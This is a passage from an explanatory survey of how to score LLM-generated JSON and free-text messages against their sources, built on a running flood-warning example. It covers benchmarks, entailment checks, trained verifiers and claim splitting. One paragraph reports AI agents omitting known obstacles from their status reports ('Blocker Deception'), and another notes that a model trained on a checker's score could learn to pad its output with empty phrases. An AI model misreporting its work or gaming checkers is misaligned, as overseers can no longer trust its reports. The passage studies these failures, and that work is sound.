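Their test needs no human annotation. A program describes a record in plain sentences, such as one stating that the value 101 belongs at the path root/users/id, and a model has to rebuild the record from the description. Fifteen open models did this for 3,800 records. On nested data, the content score varied much more between results (variance 0.060) than ROUGE-2 (0.015) or BLEU (0.006), two older measures of word overlap. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the older measures hide real differences between models. This is plausible, but the variance doesn't prove it, because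 a noisy score would also vary. The test also measures only how well models copy values into a structure, because the description already states every value and its place.

Tree edit distance has two weaknesses for JSON. The usual algorithms are designed for trees in which the order of the branches matters, but the order of JSON fields does not, and Drchal notes that computing the exact distance without a fixed order is NP-hard. The distance also treats `userName` and `user_name` as different labels.

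Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STED and Consistency Scoring*, address both. STED, short for Semantic Tree Edit Distance, works level by level:

1. It splits field names into ordinary words, so `userName` becomes "user name".
2. It compares names and text values by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. It compares numbers exactly.
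3. It pairs the branches with the Hungarian algorithm, so their order does not matter.
4. It adds up the cost of the matched pairs, adds a small penalty for unmatched branches, and divides by the number of branches on the larger side.

In symbols, with d for the cost of the matched pairs and u for the difference in the number of branches:

STED = 1 − min(1, (d + 0.1 × u) / branches on the larger side)

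Wang and colleagues tested STED on 2,400 altered records, made from 75 originals. Some alterations were harmless and others were not. The table gives the average similarity to the original, where 1 means identical:

| Alteration | Plain tree edit distance | STED | BERTScore | DeepDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All field names replaced by equivalents | 0.759 | 0.856 | 0.988 | 0.913 |
| Values reworded, same meaning | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.960 | 0.805 |
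| Values changed in meaning | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.799 |
| Nested fields made flat | 0.000 | 0.051 | 0.897 | 0.809 |
| Flat fields made nested | 0.506 | 0.000 | 0.989 | 0.781 |

BERTScore compares texts by word embeddings, and DeepDiff is a rule-based tool for comparing data. The plain tree distance in this test compared only structure, so changed values never lowered its score. STED handles structure as intended. It tolerates new field names but gives a score near zero to a record whose nesting has changed, a change that would break a program reading the record.

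Its scores for content are much less useful. Records with false values average 0.954 and records with harmless rewording average 0.981, but some harmless rewordings score as low as 0.918 and some changes in meaning score 1.000. The threshold that Wang and colleagues suggest for separating real changes from rewording would therefore often fail for a single message. Renaming the fields also lowers the score more than falsifying the values does.

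The formula partly explains this. In the flood warning's list of areas, Lower Town matches with no penalty and the one unmatched area adds a penalty of 0.1, so the list scores 1 − (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.95, even though it omits half the places at risk.

Wang and colleagues designed STED mainly to measure how similar a model's records are when it answers the same request repeatedly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept the same structure almost every time, even at settings that make output more random. This consistency doesn't show that the records are accurate, because a model could write the same wrong time, such as 22:00, in every run.

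Drchal's tool also aligns trees, but it uses no embeddings or language model, so it returns the same score each time. It also handles records that refer to each other by identifier, as they often do. In Drchal's example, a model describes a company's staff and renumbers every person. The renumbering doesn't lower the score, because the tool first matches the new numbers to the old ones. The score drops to 0.77 because the model also left out an intern, swapped two agenda items, misspelled another and got a year wrong.

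### The Structured Output Benchmark

The Structured Output Benchmark of Singh and colleagues is the largest of the recent tests that check values as well as form. In it, 21 models answered questions about 5,000 sets of Wikipedia paragraphs, 209 scanned documents and 115 meetings. The models received the scans and meetings as text transcripts, so the benchmark tests extraction, not vision or speech recognition. People wrote or reviewed the schemas and correct answers, with a language model as a second checker.

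The main score is value accuracy:

Value accuracy = number of reference paths where the output has exactly the right value / number of reference paths

A second score, which Singh and colleagues call faithfulness, replaces the yes-or-no comparison with word overlap:

Faithfulness = average, over all reference paths, of the word-overlap F1 between the right value and the output's value

A missing path scores zero on both. Despite its name, faithfulness compares the output with the reference answer and not with the source text.

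If the output does not parse or violates the schema, both scores become zero. For example, the flood warning would score zero for all its facts if it gave the level as "4.2 m". A low path F1 also reduces both scores. For Wikipedia questions, an output scores zero if its path F1 is below 0.95. For scans and meetings, the penalty grows gradually as the path F1 falls below 0.90.

The flood warning's value accuracy is 5/8 = 0.625, but the missing area lowers its path F1 to 0.933. It would therefore score 0.625 under the rule for scans and meetings and zero under the rule for Wikipedia questions. If the model had invented a second area instead of leaving it out, all eight paths would be present and the message would score 0.625 under both rules. The Wikipedia rule thus gives a higher score for inventing an area than for omitting one, which is the wrong incentive for a warning.

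These are the results of the model with the best value accuracy on each type of source:

| Source | Best model | Value accuracy | Faithfulness | Satisfies the schema | Entire record right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 83.0% | 88.4% | 97.2% | 52.6% |
| Scanned documents | Gemma-4-31B | 67.2% | 83.7% | 99.5% | 11.3% |
| Meetings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 46.4% | 86.0% | under 1% |

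The gap between schema compliance and value accuracy can be even wider on meetings, where Qwen3-30B satisfied the schema 99.1% of the time but got 19.7% of the values right. Accuracy drops on meetings partly because the transcripts are long, averaging about 7,400 tokens against 900 for the text questions. Exact-match scoring probably also contributes, since answers about a conversation, such as a list of action items, can have many correct wordings. The gap between value accuracy and faithfulness is widest on meetings. Model rankings also change with the source. GPT-5.4 was third on text and ninth on scanned documents.

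Singh and colleagues also tested three models on the meetings with constrained decoding. Value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Because an invalid record scores zero, some of that change comes from the pass rate alone. Dividing value accuracy by the pass rate gives a rough estimate of accuracy among the valid records:

| Model | Satisfies the schema | Value accuracy | Accuracy among valid records (estimate) |
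|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

The last column hardly moves, so the constraints changed how many records were valid and did little for the values inside them.

Singh and colleagues list several limits. Exact match penalises synonyms, and numbered paths penalise reordered lists. About 3% of the text answers may still contain errors. People wrote the meeting transcripts, so a system that had to transcribe the speech itself would do worse. The thresholds are fixed, and they did not test the effect of this choice. The company JigsawStack also has a conflict of interest, because it built the benchmark and entered its own extraction model, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth overall. The second checker was a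 Gemini model, and Gemini models were among those tested. Neither fact shows that the results are wrong, and JigsawStack has released the data and code so others can check them.

### Two other benchmarks

Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) published *LLMStructBench* in the same year as *ExtractBench*. The three benchmarks score similar tasks very differently:

| Benchmark | Sources | Test items | Rule for a match | Best result |
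|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Wikipedia, scans, meetings | 5,324 | same value at the same path | 83.0% of values, on text |
| Tenckhoff and colleagues | synthetic emails | 995 | exact, with partial credit for near misses | field score of 0.96 |
| Ferguson and colleagues | PDF files | 35 | a separate rule for each field | 6.9% of fields |

Tenckhoff and colleagues tested 22 open models, plus GPT-4o for comparison, on emails such as sick notes and support requests. The field score is an F1 that gives values three times the weight of field names. A number written as a string gets partial credit, as does a slightly misspelled name. GPT-4o and Gemma3-27B scored 0.96, but each got only about half of the records entirely right. Even when most fields are right, many records can contain an error. If a record has six fields and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others,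 only 0.9⁶ = 53% of records have no error.

Phi3-3.8B scored 0.95 on fields but 0.01 on complete records, which shows how misleading the field score can be. The model often failed to return readable JSON, so the field score probably leaves out outputs that did not parse. These emails are also easier than real ones, because GPT-4o wrote them from finished records and the researchers removed cases where the email and the record disagreed.

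Tenckhoff and colleagues also compared ways of asking for JSON. When the schema and an example appeared only in the prompt, 1,597 outputs failed completely and 7,791 were entirely correct. When the software also enforced the schema, complete failures fell to 18, but correct records also fell slightly, to 7,646. Among the DeepSeek-R1 models, missing fields disappeared and almost every remaining faulty record contained a wrong value. As in the meetings test, enforcing the schema did not improve the content.

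*ExtractBench* reports by far the lowest scores. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, filled in schemas from 35 PDF files, and only 4.6% of the fields passed. Every field in an invalid output counts as a failure, and 51% of outputs were valid. Among valid outputs, 72.9% of the fields passed.

Most of the gap comes from company financial reports, whose schema has 369 fields. No model produced a valid record for any of the seven reports, which account for 84% of all the fields scored. Leaving them out raises the pass rate to 28.0%, while giving each of the five document types equal weight instead makes it 21.6%. Some of the 103 invalid outputs had nothing to do with reading the documents. Twenty arose because Claude's service did not accept PDFs of more than 100 pages, and 31 came from a stray comma that a more lenient parser would have ignored. Ferguson and colleagues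 warn against taking 72.9% as the models' real accuracy either, because the valid outputs came mostly from the easier documents.

Turning on the providers' structured-output modes cut the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%. All three providers rejected the résumé schema, although models had filled it in validly 62% of the time from a prompt alone. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%.

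Strict rules for lists also lower the scores. For sports results, 90% of the outputs were valid but only 12.5% of the fields passed, because a list of athletes could fail for structural differences even when most of its individual values were right.

Reference records take a lot of work to produce. People spent about eight hours on the correct answers for each financial report, and 67.9 hours on all 35 documents. An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *ExtractBench* (2026), requires models to give the page number and position on the page for each value. This could make checking easier, because a person can look up the source of a doubtful figure directly.

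## How is free text checked against its source?

A warning on a phone screen is free text, and many JSON records include a free-text field, such as the reasoning that Fadurudeen's weather assistant returns. A program has to work out which facts the sentences contain before it can compare them with the values in the source.

Suppose the model had written the flood warning like this:

> The river at Harlow Bridge stands at 4.2 m and will peak at 4.6 m at 21:00. Residents of Lower Town should leave by 22:00.

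The text has the same three faults as the JSON message and also leaves out the time of issue. A correct reference message would be:

> The river at Harlow Bridge stands at 4.2 m and will peak at 4.9 m at 21:00. Residents of Lower Town and Mill Lane should leave by 19:00.

Models make errors even when they are given the source. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard by the company Vectara that measures how often models add unsupported content when they summarise a document. In October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%.

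### Word overlap

The word-overlap F1 used for single values also works on whole texts. ROUGE-1, one of the older automatic scores, compares a message with a reference message in this way. The false warning has 25 words, the reference has 28, and they share 23:

F1 = 2 × 23 / (25 + 28) = 0.87

Another warning gets every fact right but uses different words: "Get out of Lower Town and Mill Lane by 19:00. Harlow Bridge now reads 4.2 m, rising to a 4.9 m crest at 21:00." It has 24 words and shares 16 with the 28-word reference, so its F1 is 2 × 16 / (24 + 28) = 0.62. The incorrect warning scores higher, even though it could get people killed.

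Scores based on embeddings, such as BERTScore, are less affected by rewording. However, two sentences with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings if they differ only by a word such as "not", as Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of 64 studies on fact-checking with language models, conclude that neither kind of score measures factual correctness. Both are still useful for detecting messages about entirely the wrong subject.

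### Entailment between sentences

One text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true. "The river will peak at 4.9 m at 21:00" entails "The river will peak this evening", but it does not entail a peak of 4.6 m. Researchers train models on pairs of sentences to recognise this relation, a task called natural language inference (NLI). The models estimate the probabilities that the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

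SummaC, which Laban and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses an NLI model to score summaries. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, describe the procedure:

1. The program splits the source and the summary into sentences.
2. For every pair, the NLI model estimates the probability that the source sentence entails the summary sentence.
3. For each summary sentence, the program keeps the highest probability.
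4. It averages these values. Another version replaces the maximum with a small trained model.

Here is the calculation for the flood warning, with the source record written out as sentences and illustrative probabilities:

| Source sentence | "The river … at 21:00." | "Residents … by 22:00." |
|---|---|---|
| The river at Harlow Bridge stands at 4.2 m. | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| The river will peak at 4.9 m at 21:00. | 0.02 | 0.01 |
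| Residents of Lower Town and Mill Lane should leave by 19:00. | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Highest | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The score is (0.06 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.05. This warning deserves a low score, but the correct reference message would also score low. Its first sentence combines the current level with the peak, and no single source sentence contains both, so the highest probability would stay low even though every fact is right. Warnings condense their sources, so a method that uses one source sentence at a time suits them poorly.

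Wrong deadlines can be harder to catch. If the source tells residents to leave by 19:00 and the generated message says 22:00, the message is wrong. But anyone who leaves by 19:00 has also left by 22:00, so a strictly literal reader could hold that the source entails the later deadline. Whether an NLI model classifies the message as entailed depends on how people labelled similar pairs in its training data.

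### Questions and answers

Another family of methods turns the message into questions. One model writes questions that the message answers, a second model answers the same questions from the source, and the program compares the two sets of answers. QAGS introduced this approach in 2020, and QAFactEval followed in 2022. For the flood warning, with the answers compared by word overlap, the result could look like this:

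| Question | Answer in the message | Answer in the source | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How high is the river at Harlow Bridge? | 4.2 m | 4.2 m | 1.00 |
| How high will it peak? | 4.6 m | 4.9 m | 0.50 |
| When will it peak? | 21:00 | 21:00 | 1.00 |
| Which areas should people leave? | Lower Town | Lower Town and Mill Lane | 0.57 |
| By when? | 22:00 | 19:00 | 0.00 |

The average is 0.61. The false peak scores half a point because both answers contain the letter "m", so a real system needs a better way to compare answers, and it has all the matching problems that arise with fields. The advantage is that a reader can see what went wrong, because one column has 4.6 m and the other has 4.9 m.

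The method depends on the wording of the questions. If the first model generates the question "Who should leave by 22:00?", the false deadline is already part of the question. The second model may answer "residents of Lower Town and Mill Lane" without flagging the deadline, and the check misses the error.

### Small trained verifiers

Since 2024, much of the work has gone into models that read a document and a claim together and decide whether the document supports the claim. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained an early one, MiniCheck, on synthetic factual errors. With 770 million parameters, it matched GPT-4's accuracy at roughly 1/400 of the cost. Cost matters because a checker may have to run once for every sentence. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* estimates that, at the prices of the time, checking a response with GPT-4 could easily cost more than ten times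 as much as generating it.

That leaderboard comes from the MiniCheck team and has become the usual test for such verifiers. It combines 11 datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim, with 29,320 claims in the test set. The documents include news articles, meeting transcripts and Wikipedia pages. None of the datasets is a collection of alerts or situation reports. The score is balanced accuracy:

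Balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected) / 2

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. In the dataset of CNN news summaries, 501 of 558 claims are supported, so a checker that approved every claim would be right 90% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%. The leaderboard calculates balanced accuracy for each dataset and averages the 11 results.

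Hobbs and Hinson read the leaderboard in November 2026, and *ThinknCheck* (2026) gives results for some older models:

| System | Type | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | general model with a prompt | 75.9 |
| MiniCheck-7B | trained verifier | 77.4 |
| nimble-v4 | decision model, 9 billion parameters | 77.8 |
| ThinknCheck | trained verifier, 1 billion parameters | 78.1 |
| Clef | decision model, 27 billion parameters | 79.0 |
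| nimble-v4-max | decision model, 27 billion parameters | 79.5 |
| GauntletScore | three models combined | 79.5 |

A decision model answers a closed question with a probability instead of generating text. Several companies released decision models in 2026, and these models held the top five places. Scores have risen by only about two points since MiniCheck-7B. Training matters more than size; for example, ThinknCheck writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and when its developers trained the same small model on verdicts alone, it reached only 57.5.

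Differences of a point between the top systems mean little. Hobbs and Hinson calculate a 95% interval of 78.5 to 80.5 for their own system, and the scores of both nimble-v4-max and Clef fall within it. Averages also hide how much scores differ between datasets. The six best published systems score between 88.6 and 91.6 on REVEAL, which tests steps of reasoning, and between 59.0 and 60.6 on ExpertQA, which consists of answers to experts' questions.

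A verifier that scores high on one subject may not do so on another. On SciFact, a separate test with scientific claims, MiniCheck-7B had a balanced accuracy of 50.0, which is chance level, and ThinknCheck reached 64.7. Anyone who wants to use a verifier on flood warnings would therefore have to test it on them.

Two checkers with similar scores can also make different mistakes. GauntletScore asks two fast decision models about each part of a claim, and also asks a slower general model unless the first two both find the claim supported with high confidence. It counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree. Averaged over the datasets, it accepted 81.9% of supported claims and rejected 77.2% of unsupported ones. The better of the two decision models, used alone, accepted 89.1% and rejected 66.6%. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore and keep its code closed,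 but they have published its verdict on every claim, so others can recompute the score.

Even a good checker produces many false alarms when most claims are supported. The largest dataset, RAGTruth, has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. GauntletScore rejected 90.8% of the unsupported claims (about 1,150) and 15.1% of the supported ones (about 2,280). About two-thirds of the rejected claims were therefore supported, and a duty officer who had to review every rejection would soon stop looking carefully.

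*InFi-Check* (2026) trains models with eight billion parameters to label the type of error, which a yes-or-no verdict does not identify. In a warning, these labels could distinguish a wrong figure from an invented instruction, which need different corrections.

### Splitting a text into claims

If a verifier judges the whole flood warning at once, it can only answer no. To find out how much of the text is right, a program can split it into claims, each of which it can check on its own. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, made this approach popular. A language model breaks a text into short statements with one fact each, a second step checks each statement against a trusted source, and the score is a precision:

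Factual precision = supported claims / all claims

The flood warning splits into five claims:

| Claim | Supported by the source record? |
|---|---|
| The river at Harlow Bridge stands at 4.2 m. | yes |
| The river will peak at 4.6 m. | no |
| The river will peak at 21:00. | yes |
| Residents of Lower Town should leave. | yes |
| Residents should leave by 22:00. | no |

When the message is split into five claims, its precision is 3/5 = 0.60. Given the same message and source, another program, or the same one on another run, might combine the height and time of the peak into one claim, and the area and deadline into another. That gives three claims, and the source supports only the one about the current level, so the precision is 1/3 = 0.33.

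| How the program splits the warning | Claims | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Sentences | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Three claims | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Five claims | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Five claims and two trivial ones | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |

A claim counts as supported only if every part of it is right, so one false detail means that the true details in the same claim earn no credit. Smaller claims limit this problem, but splitting the text too finely can produce trivial claims. The last row adds "There is a river at Harlow Bridge" and "Lower Town has residents", which an overly fine split might well extract. Both raise the score without giving residents any useful information.

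Splitting text into very small claims can also hide errors. Suppose the source told Lower Town to leave by 19:00 and a second district to leave by 22:00, and the message swapped the two deadlines. The source would support both "Residents of Lower Town should leave" and "Residents should leave by 22:00". The error appears only in the combined claim that residents of Lower Town should leave by 22:00. Each claim therefore needs to include who should do what by when. For a warning, the three-claim version does this better, although its score looks harsher.

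A figure such as "60% of claims supported" means little unless the reader knows how the text was split into claims, and two systems' scores are comparable only if the same splitter processed both outputs.

Hobbs and Hinson report their largest gain on the CNN summaries, which have several sentences and are mostly right. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while the better decision model, which read each summary as a whole, caught 21. Of 15 claims that only GauntletScore judged correctly, eight depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time. Typical errors were a wrong time or quantity, or two sides swapped, much like those in the flood warning. GauntletScore missed the other 24 unsupported summaries, although its result was the best on the leaderboard for that dataset.

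On WiCE, which checks Wikipedia sentences against the pages they cite, the engine did worse than the same decision model, accepting 71% of the supported claims where the model accepted 88%. Because the engine examines every part of a claim, many of its mistakes came from being too strict. It rejected fair paraphrases and claims that included a trivial detail missing from the source.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of splitting, because GauntletScore also combines several models. On a sample of the CNN claims, the general model that serves as its third reader scored 75.0 when it read each summary whole, against 77.1 for the full GauntletScore. A stronger reader may therefore achieve much of the same gain without splitting. GauntletScore's lead over the two decision models also grew with the length of the source, from under one point for documents shorter than 200 words to about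 three points for those of 800 words or more. A flood record has eight facts, so splitting would probably improve the verdict less there, though it would still show which claim failed.

A program can check numbers by looking for them in the source, but prose gives numbers in many forms ("just under five metres", "9 pm") that a strict comparison does not recognise. GauntletScore included a rule of this kind. When the rule decided the verdict, it correctly rejected 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. The test had about three and a half times as many supported claims as unsupported ones, so the rule rejected roughly the same share of each.

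### Omissions

All of these checks start from the claims in the message, so they don't detect omissions. Leaving out the Mill Lane district doesn't lower the flood warning's precision. If the whole warning were "The river at Harlow Bridge stands at 4.2 m", its precision would be 1/1, even though it doesn't tell anyone to leave.

To check for omissions, the program needs a list of the facts that the message should contain. It can then use the same verifier in reverse, treating the message as the document and each required fact as the claim. Recall is the share of required facts that the message supports.

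RAGAS, a widely used toolkit for evaluating systems that answer from retrieved documents, includes a measure called factual correctness. According to Gharsallah and colleagues, it uses a language model to split both the answer and a reference answer into claims, checks each text's claims against the other by entailment, and calculates precision, recall and F1. The generated text supports three of the six claims in the reference flood warning: the current level, the height of the peak, the time of the peak, that Lower Town should leave, that Mill Lane should leave, and the deadline.

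Precision = 3/5 = 0.60

Recall = 3/6 = 0.50

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.50 / (0.60 + 0.50) = 0.55

The list of facts can also come straight from the source record. The text gives four of the eight facts correctly (the station, the current level, the peak time and Lower Town), so recall is again 0.50. The missing time of issue now counts as an omission. Whether it should count depends on the channel, because a phone shows when an alert arrived and a printed notice does not.

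Making the list for a long source requires judging which facts are important. Most facts in the 1,100 documents that Decostanzi and colleagues gave their system do not belong in a situation report, so recall against the whole source would give every good summary a low score. Kumar's 15 expected kinds of information are one way to build a list without writing a full reference report. Plain recall also gives every fact equal weight, although omitting Mill Lane is worse than omitting the name of the gauge.

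A model can also write questions from the source and look for the answers in the message. The question "Which areas should people leave?" then reveals that the warning omits Mill Lane. In the earlier table, the same question revealed the omission only because the warning happened to mention one of the two areas.

Omissions are a problem in the status reports that AI agents write about their own work. In OpenAI's tests, the two models it released in November 2026 did about as well as the previous model on most measures of alignment. But they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to the safety overview reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the omissions rose in two tests and concerned things that had blocked the work, such as a missing file. Instructions added to Codex, the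 company's coding agent, reduced them substantially. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception".

Suppose an agent has to update three tables, cannot find the file for the third, and reports, "I updated the sales and staff tables and checked the totals." Every claim is true, and a verifier using the agent's full log as its source would approve them all. Precision is perfect, but the reader believes the job is finished. A recall check would first collect the obstacles from the log, such as failed commands, missing files and refused permissions, and then look for each in the report. Software can collect many of these automatically, but deciding which ones the reader needs is harder because agents run into many errors that they soon fix.

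### Testing the checkers with planted errors

One way to find out whether a score responds to errors is to add errors to a correct text and see whether the score falls. Three earlier benchmarks, which Gharsallah and colleagues review, prepared the ground:

| Benchmark | Material | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| GO FIGURE (2021) | summaries with a known number of inserted errors, scored by ten metrics | ROUGE sometimes rose as the number of errors grew |
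| TRUE (2022) | 11 datasets labelled by people, converted to yes-or-no labels | entailment and question-answering methods did best and complemented each other |
| BUMP (2023) | 889 pairs of summaries, in which people inserted exactly one error | the metrics best at separating good from bad summaries were not always the ones that scored the faulty version of a pair lower |

TRUE also examined 80 examples where its three best metrics all disagreed with the human label, and found that the label was wrong in 35 of them.

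Gharsallah and colleagues wanted to know whether a score falls step by step as a text gets worse. They took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with an answer of 250 to 700 characters, typically from Wikipedia, and produced five versions of every answer:

1. A language model paraphrased the correct answer. This is version A0.
2. A program marked the phrases that carry facts, such as dates, names and quantities, and dropped those that overlapped with the question.
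3. A language model ranked the remaining phrases by importance. The program kept the top share, for example 80%, and dealt them into four groups, each with a mix of more and less important facts.
4. A language model replaced the first group with plausible falsehoods to make A1, then the second group as well to make A2, and so on up to A4.

In one example, the date of the Declaration of Independence changes from July 4, 1776 to August 5, 1776 in A1 and to August 5, 1781 in A2. By A4, the text describes the colonies as escaping Spanish rule.

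Because language models inserted the errors, the researchers compared the results with versions written by a human expert. Two evaluators saw both versions for 20 questions without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better fitted the intended level of error. Excluding A0, 82.5% of the 80 comparisons ended in a tie or mixed preferences, and the average preference leaned slightly towards the machine's versions. These versions therefore met the researchers' criterion of not being clearly worse than the expert's. However, the evaluators made the same choice in only 41 of the 80 comparisons, and their kappa was 0.113, barely above chance. Some disagreement is expected when two versions are equally good, but agreement this low still makes the validation weak.

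The researchers then scored all 500 answers with three kinds of method. LLM judges compared each answer with the reference and gave it a whole number from 1 to 5. RAGAS split both texts into claims. A cheaper variant used an open model for the splitting and a small NLI model for the checking. The table shows how closely the scores followed the planted errors, where −1 would be perfect, since scores should fall as errors increase:

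| Method | Model | Linear correlation (Pearson) | Rank correlation (Kendall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Splitting and NLI | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Splitting and NLI | Gemma 3, 12 billion | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Judge | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Judge | Phi-4, 14 billion | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Judge | Gemma 3, 4 billion | −0.63 | −0.79 |
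| Judge | Prometheus 2, 7 billion | −0.62 | −0.70 |

Llama 3.3 did better as a splitter than as a judge. This is the most informative comparison because both rows use the same model. The largest judge model ranked the answers best, but model size hardly mattered for the splitting method.

Part of claim counting's advantage comes from the test design. Each level replaces another share of the facts, and claim counting measures exactly that. The RAGAS score fell from 1 to about 0.2, which matches the share of facts left unchanged. A judge limited to five whole-number scores has less room to show small changes. Claim counting also treats all errors alike, although in the flood warning a wrong deadline is far more dangerous than a wrong current water level.

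The six judge models are also old. All are open-weight models released in 2024 or early 2025. The researchers first presented these experiments at a French workshop in 2025 and left them unchanged in the 2026 paper. Newer evidence suggests that the gap may have narrowed. On a sample of 2,992 claims from LLM-AggreFact, Hobbs and Hinson's general model scored 79.6 when it read each claim once as a whole, and their full engine scored 80.0, which is within the margin of error. That test covered only yes-or-no judgments on single claims, however, so a current model might still grade longer answers badly.

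The study did not test whether scores stay the same when a change leaves the facts intact. Gharsallah and colleagues cite Ramprasad and Wallace, who found that empty phrases such as "the document discusses" can raise the scores given by specialised checkers, including MiniCheck. Prompted language models were less affected. A system trained to maximise such a checker's score could learn to add such phrases.

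Some of the planted errors are also too easy to find. In the A1 version of the Independence Day answer, Congress adopts the Declaration on August 5, after voting for independence "two days earlier, on July 2". A judge could notice that these dates conflict without looking at the reference.

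## How can a program tell whether a message makes sense in itself?

The flood warning gives people until 22:00 to leave, an hour after the river peaks. A reader can notice this without the source record, so a program can look for such faults without a source or reference message. What it should look for depends on what "coherence" means, and researchers use the word in three senses.

### Three meanings of coherence

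Consistency means that no part of a message conflicts with another. The flood warning fails on this count.

Order and reference affect how a message's sentences connect. For example, the sentences in "It will peak at 21:00. Leave by 19:00. The river at Harlow Bridge stands at 4.2 m" don't conflict, but the reader doesn't learn what "it" is until the end.

Support means that the conclusions follow from the reasons given. "The river stands at 4.2 m, so residents should leave by 19:00" is consistent and easy to read, but the current level doesn't explain the deadline, which depends on the peak at 21:00.

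Papers often merge fluency, correct grammar and logical flow. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, use "coherence" to cover all three in their study of texts in which a language model explains another program's prediction.

For a short message, consistency matters most, because people who receive conflicting instructions may follow the wrong one. Order matters less, since the order of fields in a JSON record carries no meaning and a text of two sentences is hard to order badly. Support matters when a message gives reasons, as the records from Fadurudeen's weather assistant do. A situation report of several pages needs consistency, good order and support.

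### Rules across fields

JSON Schema cannot compare two fields, but a few lines of code can. People write down the relations that must hold between fields, and the program tests each one:

```python
rules = [
    lambda m: m["level_m"] <= m["peak_m"],
    lambda m: m["issued"] < m["leave_by"],
    lambda m: m["leave_by"] < m["peak_time"],
]
score = sum(rule(message) for rule in rules) / len(rules)
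```

| Rule | Flood warning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The current level is not above the peak | 4.2 ≤ 4.6 | holds |
| The time of issue is before the deadline | 14:20 < 22:00 | holds |
| The deadline is before the peak | 22:00 < 21:00 | fails |

The score is 2/3 = 0.67. The check is exact, takes very little compute and shows which rule failed. But the average doesn't reflect how serious the failure is, because the broken rule is the one that protects people. A system that sends warnings should therefore stop the message whenever any rule fails.

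The rules do not detect the false peak or the missing Mill Lane. The failed rule also cannot show which of its two times is wrong. If a program skips rules with missing fields, leaving out the deadline would raise the score to 1.0, because only the rule about the river level would still apply.

Rules can also reject correct messages. The times in the flood warning have no dates, so a warning issued at 23:30 with a deadline of 02:00 would break the second rule. The code compares times as text, which puts "9:00" after "21:00", so a format check has to run first. The third rule would block a later warning that rightly asks people to leave after the peak because a flood bank has weakened. Each rule assumes something about the situation, and rules catch only the errors that someone anticipated.

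### Contradictions between sentences

Free text has no fields to compare, so a program can instead use an entailment model to check each pair of sentences for contradictions. A text with n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The five claims in the flood warning make 10 pairs, and a report of 100 sentences makes 4,950. If the model wrongly flagged one pair in a hundred, it would raise about 50 false alarms for that report.

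Policy manuals pose the same problem on a larger scale. In *CLASH* (2026), As Sami, Tang and colleagues searched 100 personnel policies of a local government, which contain 1,755 clauses and therefore about 1.5 million pairs. They had planted 100 contradictions in these documents and another 50 in the regulations of a university. Their program narrows the search in steps:

1. A language model writes one sentence of context for each clause, for example that it concerns approval of holiday requests.
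2. The model also writes an invented clause that would contradict the real one. The program then looks for clauses similar to both, which leaves about 31,000 pairs.
3. A small, cheap model discards pairs that plainly do not conflict, leaving 490.
4. A second model reads each remaining pair together with the five clauses before and after each clause.

The last step matters because the next clause often contains an exception. Two clauses can also apply to different people. A warning that gives Lower Town until 19:00 and another district until 22:00 does not contradict itself, but a model that sees only the two deadlines may think so. The table compares three ways of judging the remaining pairs:

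| Method | Local government: found (of 100) | False alarms | F1 | University: found (of 50) | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 62 | 41 | 0.61 | 38 | 74 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.1, clauses alone | 81 | 29 | 0.77 | 43 | 29 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.1, with surrounding clauses | 76 | 5 | 0.84 | 43 | 6 | 0.87 |

The entailment model almost always missed conflicts over deadlines and who has authority, which are the conflicts a warning or a controller's instruction is likely to contain. Search tools and debates between several models did not improve on a single reading with the surrounding text. Asking a model to read a whole document and list its contradictions worked badly. Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick found over 90% of the planted contradictions within single documents, but raised seven or eight false alarms for each one.

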